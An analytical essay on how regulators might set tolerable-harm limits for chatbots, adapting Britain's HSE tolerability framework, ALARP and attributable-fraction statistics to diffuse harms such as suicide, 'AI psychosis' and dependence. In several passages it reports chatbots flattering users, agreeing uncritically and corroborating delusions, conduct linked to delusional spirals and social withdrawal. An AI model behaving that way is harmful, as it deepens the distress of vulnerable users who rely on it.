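# Setting tolerable-harm thresholds for conversational AI when harms are diffuse and hard to attribute

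## How regulators set limits on harm, and why chatbots are a hard case

A tolerable-harm threshold is a stated level of harm or risk above which whoever runs an activity must change or stop it. Safety regulators have set such thresholds for decades for nuclear reactors, chemical works, aircraft and other activities that bring wide benefits but occasionally kill people. Conversational AI, commonly called chatbots, is much newer to them. The term covers any system people talk to that is built on a large language model (a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce more text), whether a company sells it as a general assistant or a companion. Researchers and journalists have linked chatbot use to suicide, delusional thinking, emotional dependence and loneliness. Most of this suspected harm is diffuse, meaning that it falls on many people and has several causes in each case, so outsiders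 seldom see or trace a single instance. Regulators have no settled way of saying how much of this harm is too much.

### The British framework

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work to employees and the public, has an unusually explicit method for deciding how much risk to tolerate. The method grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE published the guidelines in 1988. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), sets out three tests that resemble the ones people apply in daily life. Some risks are too great to accept, and some are so small that they need no further precaution. Any risk in between should be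 reduced to the lowest practicable level, given the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme beyond nuclear power and drew it as a triangle with three regions, with risk increasing from bottom to top. In the unacceptable region, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it to lower the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the tolerable region, people accept the risk for its benefits, provided someone has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually require further reductions. HSE sets numerical boundaries only for risks of death.

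Tolerating a risk here means living with it to secure some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it, and expecting it to be reduced further when possible. It does not imply that everyone exposed would agree to the risk. Tolerability is not a legal standard either. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats the three regions as a policy that guides the regulator's attention, while the duty to do what is reasonably practicable is law and applies in all three. The framework is still current. HSE is republishing it as web pages and says it does not intend to change the principles, although the government told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an expert panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets it.

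HSE built the framework from three kinds of criterion, which other regulators sometimes use singly. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and in practice it usually becomes a limit on the risk anyone may be exposed to. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure with its cost, both in money. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE considered each inadequate as a universal rule. Equity-based limits tend to make assessors rely on unrealistic worst cases, which leads them to exaggerate risks and require disproportionate spending. A utility-based criterion sets no maximum risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing a few people to any risk. A technology-based criterion would require excessive controls in some industries, for example by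 making furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In the combined framework, the equity criterion governs the top region and the utility criterion predominates in the two below it, while the technology criterion supplements both throughout.

### The basic terms

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills or injures one person exposed to it. Regulators usually calculate it for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) might imagine someone who lives at the boundary fence and whose habits expose them to the most radiation.

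Societal risk is the relation between how often harmful events happen and how many people each one harms. HSE uses the term for events that kill several people at once, and counts this risk among broader "societal concerns", which also include unfairness to vulnerable groups and the loss of public trust after a disaster. An FN curve graphs the relation by plotting the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N. Regulators can use these curves to compare an industrial hazard with other risks, such as natural disasters.

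ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. The test comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. It deliberately favours safety, because the operator must adopt a safeguard unless it can show gross disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

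To make such comparisons in money, analysts need the value of a statistical life (VSL), which British official texts call the "value of preventing a fatality". This is the amount of money they assign to small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one death prevented. No one can know in advance which of those people would have died.

### What the methods take for granted

These tools were developed for a particular kind of danger, and they assume first that it comes from an installation with clear boundaries. HSE offers its numerical criterion for multiple deaths only for a "single major industrial activity", such as the chemical units that one company controls within one site boundary, a pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. It warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A chatbot has no site boundary and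 no neighbours who are more exposed than everyone else. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and 14% of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. Nor can a regulator draw the boundary around products sold as companions, because in British research that JCOTS cites, only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used such a product.

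The methods also presuppose an accident, such as an explosion, that happens at a particular time and place and that nobody afterwards doubts. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), drawing on several recent studies, reports that psychological harm from a chatbot more often builds up over weeks of conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, contrasts this kind of harm with deliberate misuse of an AI system, which involves an adversary, a definite goal and an identifiable point of failure. One affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless even if a hundred of them would harm a vulnerable user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) lists slow routes into harm, such as feeding a user's need for reassurance or encouraging dependence, but it also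 treats some failures as categorical, including helping a user to self-harm. A regulator could in principle count replies of that sort, because each is a recognisable event.

The injury is also harder to measure. HSE's numbers concern deaths because deaths are easy to define and the authorities record them. Loneliness and dependence come in degrees, and few people report them. Even when a user dies by suicide, the death certificate does not record the conversations that came before it.

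The assumption that a harm has a known cause is probably the hardest to give up. When gas from a faulty heater kills a tenant, an investigator can usually identify the heater as the cause. But a person in crisis who has been talking to a chatbot may also have a long-standing illness, a recent bereavement or no one else to talk to, and any of these may explain both the crisis and the chatbot use. People also differ in susceptibility. JCOTS notes that age and attachment style affect how readily people form intimate relationships with chatbots. The commission concludes that most studies cannot rule out other influences, and that researchers find correlations far more easily than causes.

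Regulators of familiar industries can make up for much of this with experience. ONR distinguishes rare disasters, which have little history and much uncertainty, from frequent small harms, for which the record is usually good. Harm from chatbots may well be frequent, but the record is poor, partly because the product keeps changing. The same chatbot can behave very differently in 2024 than it did in 2022, so older findings may not hold for the current version. Companies also hold the evidence in private transcripts, and JCOTS found no system of independent safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots. In Britain, by contrast, the operator of a major industrial hazard often has to submit a written safety case to the regulator, setting out the dangers and the measures against them.

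Industrial regulators have some ways of handling slow and uncertain harm. Workers who breathe in certain chemicals may develop cancer or asthma years later, and HSE often lacks the data to estimate how likely a given exposure is to cause these illnesses. HSE explains that in such cases it limits the concentration of the substance in the air rather than the probability of death. This avoids counting injuries, but it requires something measurable that everyone agrees is connected with the illness. Researchers are still working out what the equivalent measure would be for a conversation.

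### Severe harm to a few, slight harm to many

To see why the choice of method matters, suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with 800 million users, who stay the same throughout the year. The size is realistic. In 2025 WeRSM, a social media news site, reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, citing a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* now puts the figure at more than 1 billion. Everything else about the service is invented.

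Suppose that each year the service causes a severe injury, such as a suicide attempt or a delusional breakdown, in one user out of 400,000 (an invented rate). With 800 million users, that makes 2,000 people. Now suppose instead that it leaves one user in twenty (also invented) slightly lonelier than they would have been. That makes 40 million people, hardly any of whom would mention it to a doctor. Both harms are diffuse, but a limit designed for one may miss the other completely.

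The lawsuits and headlines about chatbots concern severe harm to a few people. JCOTS cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis that the *New York Times* documented within a year, and five wrongful-death suits that OpenAI faced by November 2025. These counts show that severe cases occur, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are, because they include only cases that reached a reporter or a court. Such harm is hard to regulate because a low average risk can hide a high risk to a small group. British gas safety offers a precedent. In the late 1990s gas killed about one member of the public in 1.5 million a year, a very low figure, but HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than everyone else. HSE accepted that a hazard with a low average risk can be objectionable if it bears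 unfairly on susceptible people. Vulnerable chatbot users are harder to identify than those tenants, whom HSE could find by their addresses, because they are scattered among other users and some will not know that they are vulnerable.

Evidence for slight harm to many people comes from experiments. In one that JCOTS describes, researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them uncritically found later dealings with other people more effortful and reported less satisfaction with their social lives. The loss may be small for any one person, and the experiment cannot show how long it lasts or how it would add up over a population. JCOTS also cites small, short studies in which chatbot use reduced loneliness or anxiety, so a regulator would want to weigh the benefits against the harms. HSE allowed for the possibility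 that small risks to each person could be unacceptable in total, but it judged acceptability by the political response to an event such as a railway disaster, and a slight increase in loneliness among forty million people would produce no such event.

Under the framework, severe harm to a few people is mainly a question of equity, of whether the service exposes some identifiable kind of person to more risk than anyone should bear. Slight harm to many people is a question of utility, because no individual is badly treated and the case for acting depends on the total harm. Both patterns can have the same cause. JCOTS associates sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, with both delusional spirals and withdrawal from other people.

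### Thresholds that already exist for AI

Governments and AI companies set thresholds mostly for dangers other than the diffuse harms of chatbots. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to defining when severe risks from their models would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the main developers now track three categories: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, which could, among other things, make AI systems harder for people to control. Laws in California and New York similarly focus on catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. For property damage, California's test applies to a single incident, not a year's total. Such definitions are poorly suited to losses that accumulate one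 user at a time.

The research has much the same emphasis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the fullest account of how developers might borrow risk limits from other industries. It covers only public safety and security, though a footnote says the same tools can likely be applied to other harms to society. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses ALARP to reason about AI systems that might cause an existential catastrophe. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models in safety-critical work, where a wrong output could cause injury or environmental damage. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which focuses on military systems and critical infrastructure, argues that AI safety research has yet to establish the risk thresholds needed to judge an assurance that a system is safe.

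Legislators have been quicker to address chatbots specifically. According to JCOTS, 16 American states had passed laws on them by the end of July 2026. The commission recommends six principles for legislation, covering extreme harms, design features, transparency, user choice, later review and consultation with the people affected, but none specifies a level of harm. There is little dedicated literature on how much diffuse harm a chatbot should be allowed to cause. Anyone who wants to set a limit has to draw on industrial safety, epidemiology, health economics and AI model testing, starting with an estimate of how often the harm occurs.

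## Estimating how often harm occurs

To calculate a harm rate, a regulator needs the number of injuries, the number of people who could have suffered them, and the time period. No source supplies all of these for chatbots. Companies know how many people use their products and can search the conversations, but they rarely learn what happens to a user afterwards. Doctors see the illness but usually not the conversation. Courts and newspapers may see both, but only in the few cases that someone brings to them.

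### What companies find in conversations

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites these estimates but cautions that nobody has independently verified them.

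If the hypothetical service's 800 million users all used it every week and had the same rates, about 560,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Some people belong to more than one group, so a regulator can't add the numbers together to get a total.

These figures count distress among users, not harm the chatbot caused, so they are a better guide to how many vulnerable people the service reaches than to how many it injures. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are thinking about suicide, and OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society. The 0.15% includes both people who got good advice from the chatbot in a crisis and people whom it made worse.

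A regulator also can't easily convert a weekly figure into a yearly one. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 52 times as high, or about 3.6%, if different people did each week. For the hypothetical service, those shares are 560,000 and 29 million people. The true figure must lie between them, but only the company could find it, by following individual accounts over time.

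Detection adds further uncertainty, because software that searches for something rare will raise many false alarms. A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. Suppose the hypothetical service uses a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% (both invented), and that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The detector would sort the 800 million users as follows.

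| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 9,068,000 |
| Not flagged | 120,000 | 790,812,000 | 790,932,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alarms are right. The detector wrongly flags one in a hundred of the users who show no signs, and there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than seven to one. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

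A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. In the example, the detector flags 1.1335% of users. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.89 (the sensitivity plus the specificity, minus one) recovers the true figure of 0.15%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the company believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, it would estimate the share at 0.26%, or 2.1 million people. At 98.9%, it would estimate 0.04%, or 300,000 people, and at 98.8% the formula gives a negative number.

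OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so uncommon, even small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers. It adds that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change. It did not publish its detector's error rates alongside the estimates. If a company reported that its rate had fallen from 0.15% to 0.10%, an outsider trying to base a threshold on those figures could not tell whether users were in less distress or the company had changed its definitions or software.

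There are too many alarms for human reviewers to check. At three minutes each (an invented figure), nine million alarms a week would take more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

The detector also misses people, and a better detector would only partly fix this. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. A user can also deteriorate without writing or receiving anything overtly unsafe, for example by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from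 other people. Even when the detector works, an alert is of little use if it reaches nobody. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report on failures of that kind.

Outsiders have had some access to company data. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce used it to make the simulated users in its August 2026 evaluation more realistic. The evaluation measured how models respond to people in crisis, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people come to harm.

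### Lawsuits, news stories and case reports

Lawsuits and news stories start from an injury. They can reveal kinds of harm that no one was looking for, and they often include the conversation itself. Morrin describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of exchanges with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A case like this shows how a crisis develops over months more clearly than a statistical summary could.

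Such a case becomes public only if someone finds the conversations, suspects they contributed to the harm, and takes them to a lawyer or a reporter. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody had read those exchanges, her death would not appear in any count of chatbot cases. Deaths and bizarre delusions also get more publicity than milder harm, as do cases in wealthy countries with active courts compared with those elsewhere.

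A regulator who counts news stories may count the same person twice. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) reports a review in which 71 news articles described only 36 cases. Asking clinicians produces more cases but has a similar weakness. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* inquiry in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences of patients' chatbot use. Clinicians with nothing to report had less reason to reply, and the number who replied does not show how many patients were affected.

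Medical journals have begun to publish individual cases, which have the advantage that a doctor examined the patient. Many concern "AI psychosis", a press term rather than a formal diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes what is probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal, a woman with no earlier history of psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report from June 2026, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause, and called for long-term population studies to find out how common such harm is. Case reports can establish that a harm is possible, but even a large number of them would not yield a rate, because they don't count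 how many people used chatbots.

### Psychiatric records

Hospital records do have a denominator, the number of patients treated. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) started from the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining records. This left 73 patients. In 17 cases the mention was neutral, such as a patient using ChatGPT to look up recipes. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. For the other 28, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. This last group is 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700.

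Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, though 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. By comparison, three of the 17 patients with neutral mentions and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI were in their first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people who are starting to become psychotic find the experience confusing and are eager for answers, which a chatbot will readily provide. In the first group, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new ones in only three.

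The 61% is the share of affected patients who were in a first episode. It does not directly measure the risk to someone in a first episode. To work out that risk, the researchers would need to know how many first-episode patients used chatbots without getting worse. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample has only 28 patients, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 76%. Doctors may also ask a new patient more questions about what preceded the illness than they ask someone they have treated for years, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes of first-episode patients.

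The 0.013% figure shows only that documented cases are rare, a qualification missing from the headline of a news report on the study, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026). Bergson and colleagues describe the figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but they calculated it over everyone who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety who may never have used a chatbot. The share among patients with psychosis must be higher, but they do not report how many such patients there were.

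They also write that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The numbers look similar, but they measure different things, so the incidence of harm would not make them agree. Their figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded, at some point in more than three years, that a chatbot had made their psychosis worse. OpenAI's figures are the shares of ordinary users and of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause.

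A Danish study used much the same method. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions, but also suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. That is 0.07% of the patients, five times the share at Vanderbilt. The Danish share is higher mostly because the researchers counted every kind of psychiatric harm. Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, or 0.02% of the patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt share. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

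The Danish team did not present its result as an incidence rate, since nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called the cases the tip of the iceberg. The cases became more frequent over time, but he thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The same may be true at Vanderbilt, where 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy, that month, but more people were also using chatbots by then and more doctors had heard of the problem.

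Doctors' impressions vary. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, said press coverage had led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. The Vanderbilt team began its study because its clinicians were seeing more people with delusions related to AI. These accounts are compatible because, even after May 2024, Vanderbilt recorded only about one case a month across the whole medical centre, so one psychiatrist there could have seen several while a colleague saw none.

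### Surveys and the research literature

Surveys can reach people who never see a doctor or a lawyer, but so far they have been most useful for estimating exposure. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, though some sampled the general population and others only chatbot users. It adds that comparable estimates for psychiatric patients are largely absent. Without them, nobody can restate the hospital figures as a rate among patients who use chatbots. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from RAND, a research institute, showing that as many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. The share is 22% among those aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

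Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of American psychologists in one survey had patients who used AI. This figure counts psychologists, not patients, so it gives little information about how many patients use AI. A psychologist with fifty patients would give the same answer if one of them used AI as one whose fifty patients all did.

Survey estimates of harm depend on how severe a problem must be to count. In one survey that Diel and colleagues describe, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users scored as lightly to moderately dependent. OpenAI found heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users, about one five-hundredth of that share. Both figures could be accurate, because a questionnaire can pick up mild habits that a user would never mention to the chatbot, while OpenAI looked for signs of attachment serious enough to come at the expense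 of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. But a regulator who set a limit on "dependence" without defining it could find the same service either far above or far below the limit. Diel and colleagues add that many of the questionnaires adapt scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and that no one has checked them against clinical assessments. Some also mix emotional dependence with relying on a chatbot for work.

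The review by Diel and colleagues gives the broadest view of the research. They searched five databases in September 2025, with a supplementary search that November, and selected 119 articles from 3,137. The largest group, 36 articles, concerned dependence, and more than half of these were surveys that measured chatbot use and mental health at a single point in time. Another 29 articles examined the use of chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen of those tested chatbots on invented patients, which can show that a model gives bad answers but not how often real users get such answers or what they do next. Only seven articles dealt with AI psychosis, and six of these were conceptual, with no new data. The Danish and American record studies came out too late for the search. Diel and colleagues conclude that the rate of the direct psychiatric harms discussed in the conceptual articles remains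 unclear.

The review left out research on benefits, included preprints, and did not grade study quality, so the number of articles about a harm reflects how much attention researchers pay to it and is a poor guide to how common it is. One survey in the collection suggested, contrary to the headlines, that regular users seldom encounter harmful content.

### Under-reporting

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it on at most a few thousand people, too few to reveal a rare side effect. Afterwards, regulators invite doctors and patients to report any side effects they suspect. Most go unreported, because the patient does not connect the symptom with the drug, the doctor is too busy, or both think the reaction too minor or too familiar to mention. A new drug, a dramatic injury or a recent news story also prompts more reports,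 so the number of reports can double without any change in the number of people harmed.

For this reason regulators do not treat reports divided by prescriptions as the rate of a side effect. They use the reports as signals of what to investigate. If one drug attracts far more reports of liver damage than similar drugs do, regulators look for better evidence, such as a study that measures the rate by following every patient who takes the drug.

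Tracking harm from chatbots has most of the weaknesses of this system and few of its strengths. No doctor prescribes chatbots, no pharmacist keeps a record, and no blood test shows that someone has used one. Users may also withhold information. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, observes that some patients tell their psychiatrist that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which leaves the psychiatrist without clinical evidence.

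Some cases are lost at each step between injury and official count, and the losses multiply. Suppose the hypothetical service causes 2,000 severe injuries a year, half of the people injured see a doctor, 30% of those mention the chatbot, half of their doctors write it down, and a search of the records finds 90% of the notes (all invented figures). The search would find 135 cases, about one-fifteenth of the true number. If a television documentary then raised the share of patients who mention the chatbot to 60%, the count would double to 270 with no change in the number of injuries. A regulator could correct for the losses only by knowing each of these shares, and for real chatbots they are mostly guesswork.

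Even researchers running a trial often fail to record harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) examined 171 trials of mental health apps and found that only 55 reported adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial. Pooling 13 groups of app users, the review found that 6.7% got worse. Some of them would have got worse without the app, so this is not the rate of harm from apps, but deterioration is common enough to be worth recording.

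Unlike a drug-reaction report, an entry in a public incident database need not correspond to an injured person. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, concerns the Danish record study. It treats the study as a single event, although the researchers identified 38 patients. It also states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, whereas the researchers emphasise that they did not document a direct causal link. Counting such entries would measure news coverage, with some error, rather than how often people are harmed.

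Some researchers want to apply medical methods to the problem. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* uses the vocabulary of drug safety and argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies more about causes than the evidence supports. A broader category would also include people who become depressed or stop sleeping. Morrin proposes that clinicians file brief reports of suspected episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link both to later events in the health records, such as hospital admissions and self-harm. This would connect what users say with what happens to them, which companies and hospitals now see separately. The data would still omit people who refused consent or never sought care.

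### What an absence of cases can prove

A company might argue that its chatbot is safe because millions of people have used it and no one has reported a severe injury. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much such a record proves. If no events occur in *n* independent observations, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

If each user has a probability *p* of injury in a year, the chance that *n* users all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no injuries are seen, the largest plausible rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives the rule *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the rate is below one in a million a year, a company would therefore need about 3 million user-years (one user-year is one person using the service for one year) without a single injury.

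Small studies cannot rule out rare harms. A trial that followed 1,000 people for a year and found no severe injuries would rule out only annual rates above 0.3%. At that rate, the hypothetical service could injure 2.4 million people a year.

The service accumulates 3 million user-years in about a day and a half, so it has enough users to observe. But the rule assumes that someone would notice every injury. If people noticed only one in a hundred, the company would need 300 million user-years without a report to support the same claim. If it did not know what share people noticed, it could not support any figure, however long it went without a report. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but a new model could change it.

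Among any 3 million people, some will die by suicide within a year whether or not they use a chatbot. When a company with that many users says it knows of no deaths, it can mean only that no one has linked any of these suicides to its product. Finding out whether the product contributed would require comparing its users with similar people who do not use it.

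## Attributing harm that has several causes

Comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use one could show whether the users die by suicide more often. It would not show which deaths the chatbot caused, and under some conditions it would give the wrong number of them. A regulator needs that number to compare the service with a limit, while a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused a particular death.

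### What would have happened otherwise

Epidemiologists usually define a cause by asking what would have happened without it, an approach that *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) sets out. Suppose someone uses a chatbot and then attempts suicide. The chatbot caused the attempt if the same person, at the same time, would not have attempted suicide under some other condition, such as having no chatbot. Nobody can observe both outcomes. In a few situations a single case is nearly conclusive, as when a bullet matches a particular gun, but for most illnesses researchers can only estimate an average effect by comparing groups.

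Anyone estimating the harm a chatbot causes has to specify what it is being compared with. A drug trial can compare a new drug with a placebo or with an existing drug, and the two comparisons measure different effects. The alternative to a chatbot might be no chatbot, a competitor's chatbot, or the same one with better safeguards. A chatbot could be better for its users than no chatbot and still worse than a version its maker could have released. In that case, a company that calls it beneficial and a critic who calls it harmful could both be right.

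Comparing two groups gives the right answer only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that each would have fared like the other if they had swapped places. People choose whether to use chatbots, and some use them because they are already unwell. Suppose that 7% of users and 5% of non-users have severe depression, and that severe depression makes suicide 20 times as likely (all invented figures). The users would then have about 1.2 times the suicide rate of the non-users even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers can adjust for depression if they have measured it. They can't adjust for a difference that nobody recorded, and can only calculate how large it would have to be to explain the result.

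A cause also has to come before its effect. Höfler prefers studies that follow people forward in time to those that ask about the past. Many of the surveys on chatbot dependence measured use and mental health on a single occasion, so they can't show whether loneliness led to chatbot use or resulted from it.

### Causes that suffice only together

The counterfactual definition allows an event to have several causes, because it requires only that the event would not have happened without each of them. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman developed a more detailed model, which Höfler summarises. In this model, a set of factors is together enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough if any of them were missing. For example, drinking contaminated water gives someone cholera only if other factors are also present.

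Suppose that 100 suicides among chatbot users resulted from the combinations of causes below (all invented). Each combination also includes background factors that nobody has identified.

| Factors that together sufficed | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Depression | 50 |
| Depression and job loss | 30 |
| Depression, job loss and chatbot use | 15 |
| Job loss and chatbot use | 5 |

Without depression, 95 of these people would have lived. Without job loss, 50 would have, and without the chatbot, 20. The shares are therefore 95%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 165%. The total exceeds 100% because some people count towards more than one share. The 15 people in the third row count towards all three, because removing any one of the factors would have saved them.

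A company can't argue that because depression explains 95% of the deaths, its product explains at most 5%. A regulator also can't add up the deaths attributed to separate hazards to get a total.

Some statisticians have looked for shares that add up to 100%. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* discusses a method, introduced by Eide and Gefeller, in which factors are hypothetically removed one at a time and each is assigned the additional deaths its removal prevents. Each factor's share depends on the order of removal. In the example, the chatbot's share is 20% if it is removed first, 5% if after depression alone, and zero if after job loss. Averaging over all six orders gives 70% for depression, 22.5% for job loss and 7.5% for the chatbot, which total 100%. But a regulator who removed only the chatbot would prevent 20 deaths, not 7.5, so the average is the wrong figure for deciding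 whether to act.

### The attributable fraction

Nobody has a table like that for real deaths. What researchers can sometimes estimate is the relative risk (RR), the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable people who are not exposed. From it they calculate the attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. If the baseline rate is 1, the rate among exposed people is RR and the excess is RR − 1. The excess as a share of all their cases is

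(RR − 1)/RR.

Suppose that 100 in every million users of the hypothetical service would die by suicide each year without it, and that the service has a relative risk of 1.2. Both figures are invented and separate from the 2,000 severe injuries assumed earlier. The rate would rise to 120 per million, or 16,000 extra deaths a year among 800 million users. In total, 96,000 users would die by suicide each year, of whom 80,000 would have done so without the service.

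The attributable fraction is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If a court knew only that one of the 96,000 people who died had used the chatbot, it could use this fraction to estimate a one-in-six chance that the death was among the extra deaths. The fraction exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. A service could therefore cause 16,000 deaths a year without this statistic showing that it more likely than not caused any particular one.

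The 17% is an average over all users and may not fit most of them. Suppose that all the extra deaths occur among a vulnerable 1% of users, or 8 million people, whose baseline rate is 100 per 100,000 (also invented). Without the chatbot, 8,000 of them would die, and with it, 24,000 would. Their relative risk is 3 and their attributable fraction is 67%. The attributable fraction for everyone else is zero, and the overall relative risk is still 1.2. Anyone who could identify the vulnerable group would apply 67% rather than 17% to a death within it.

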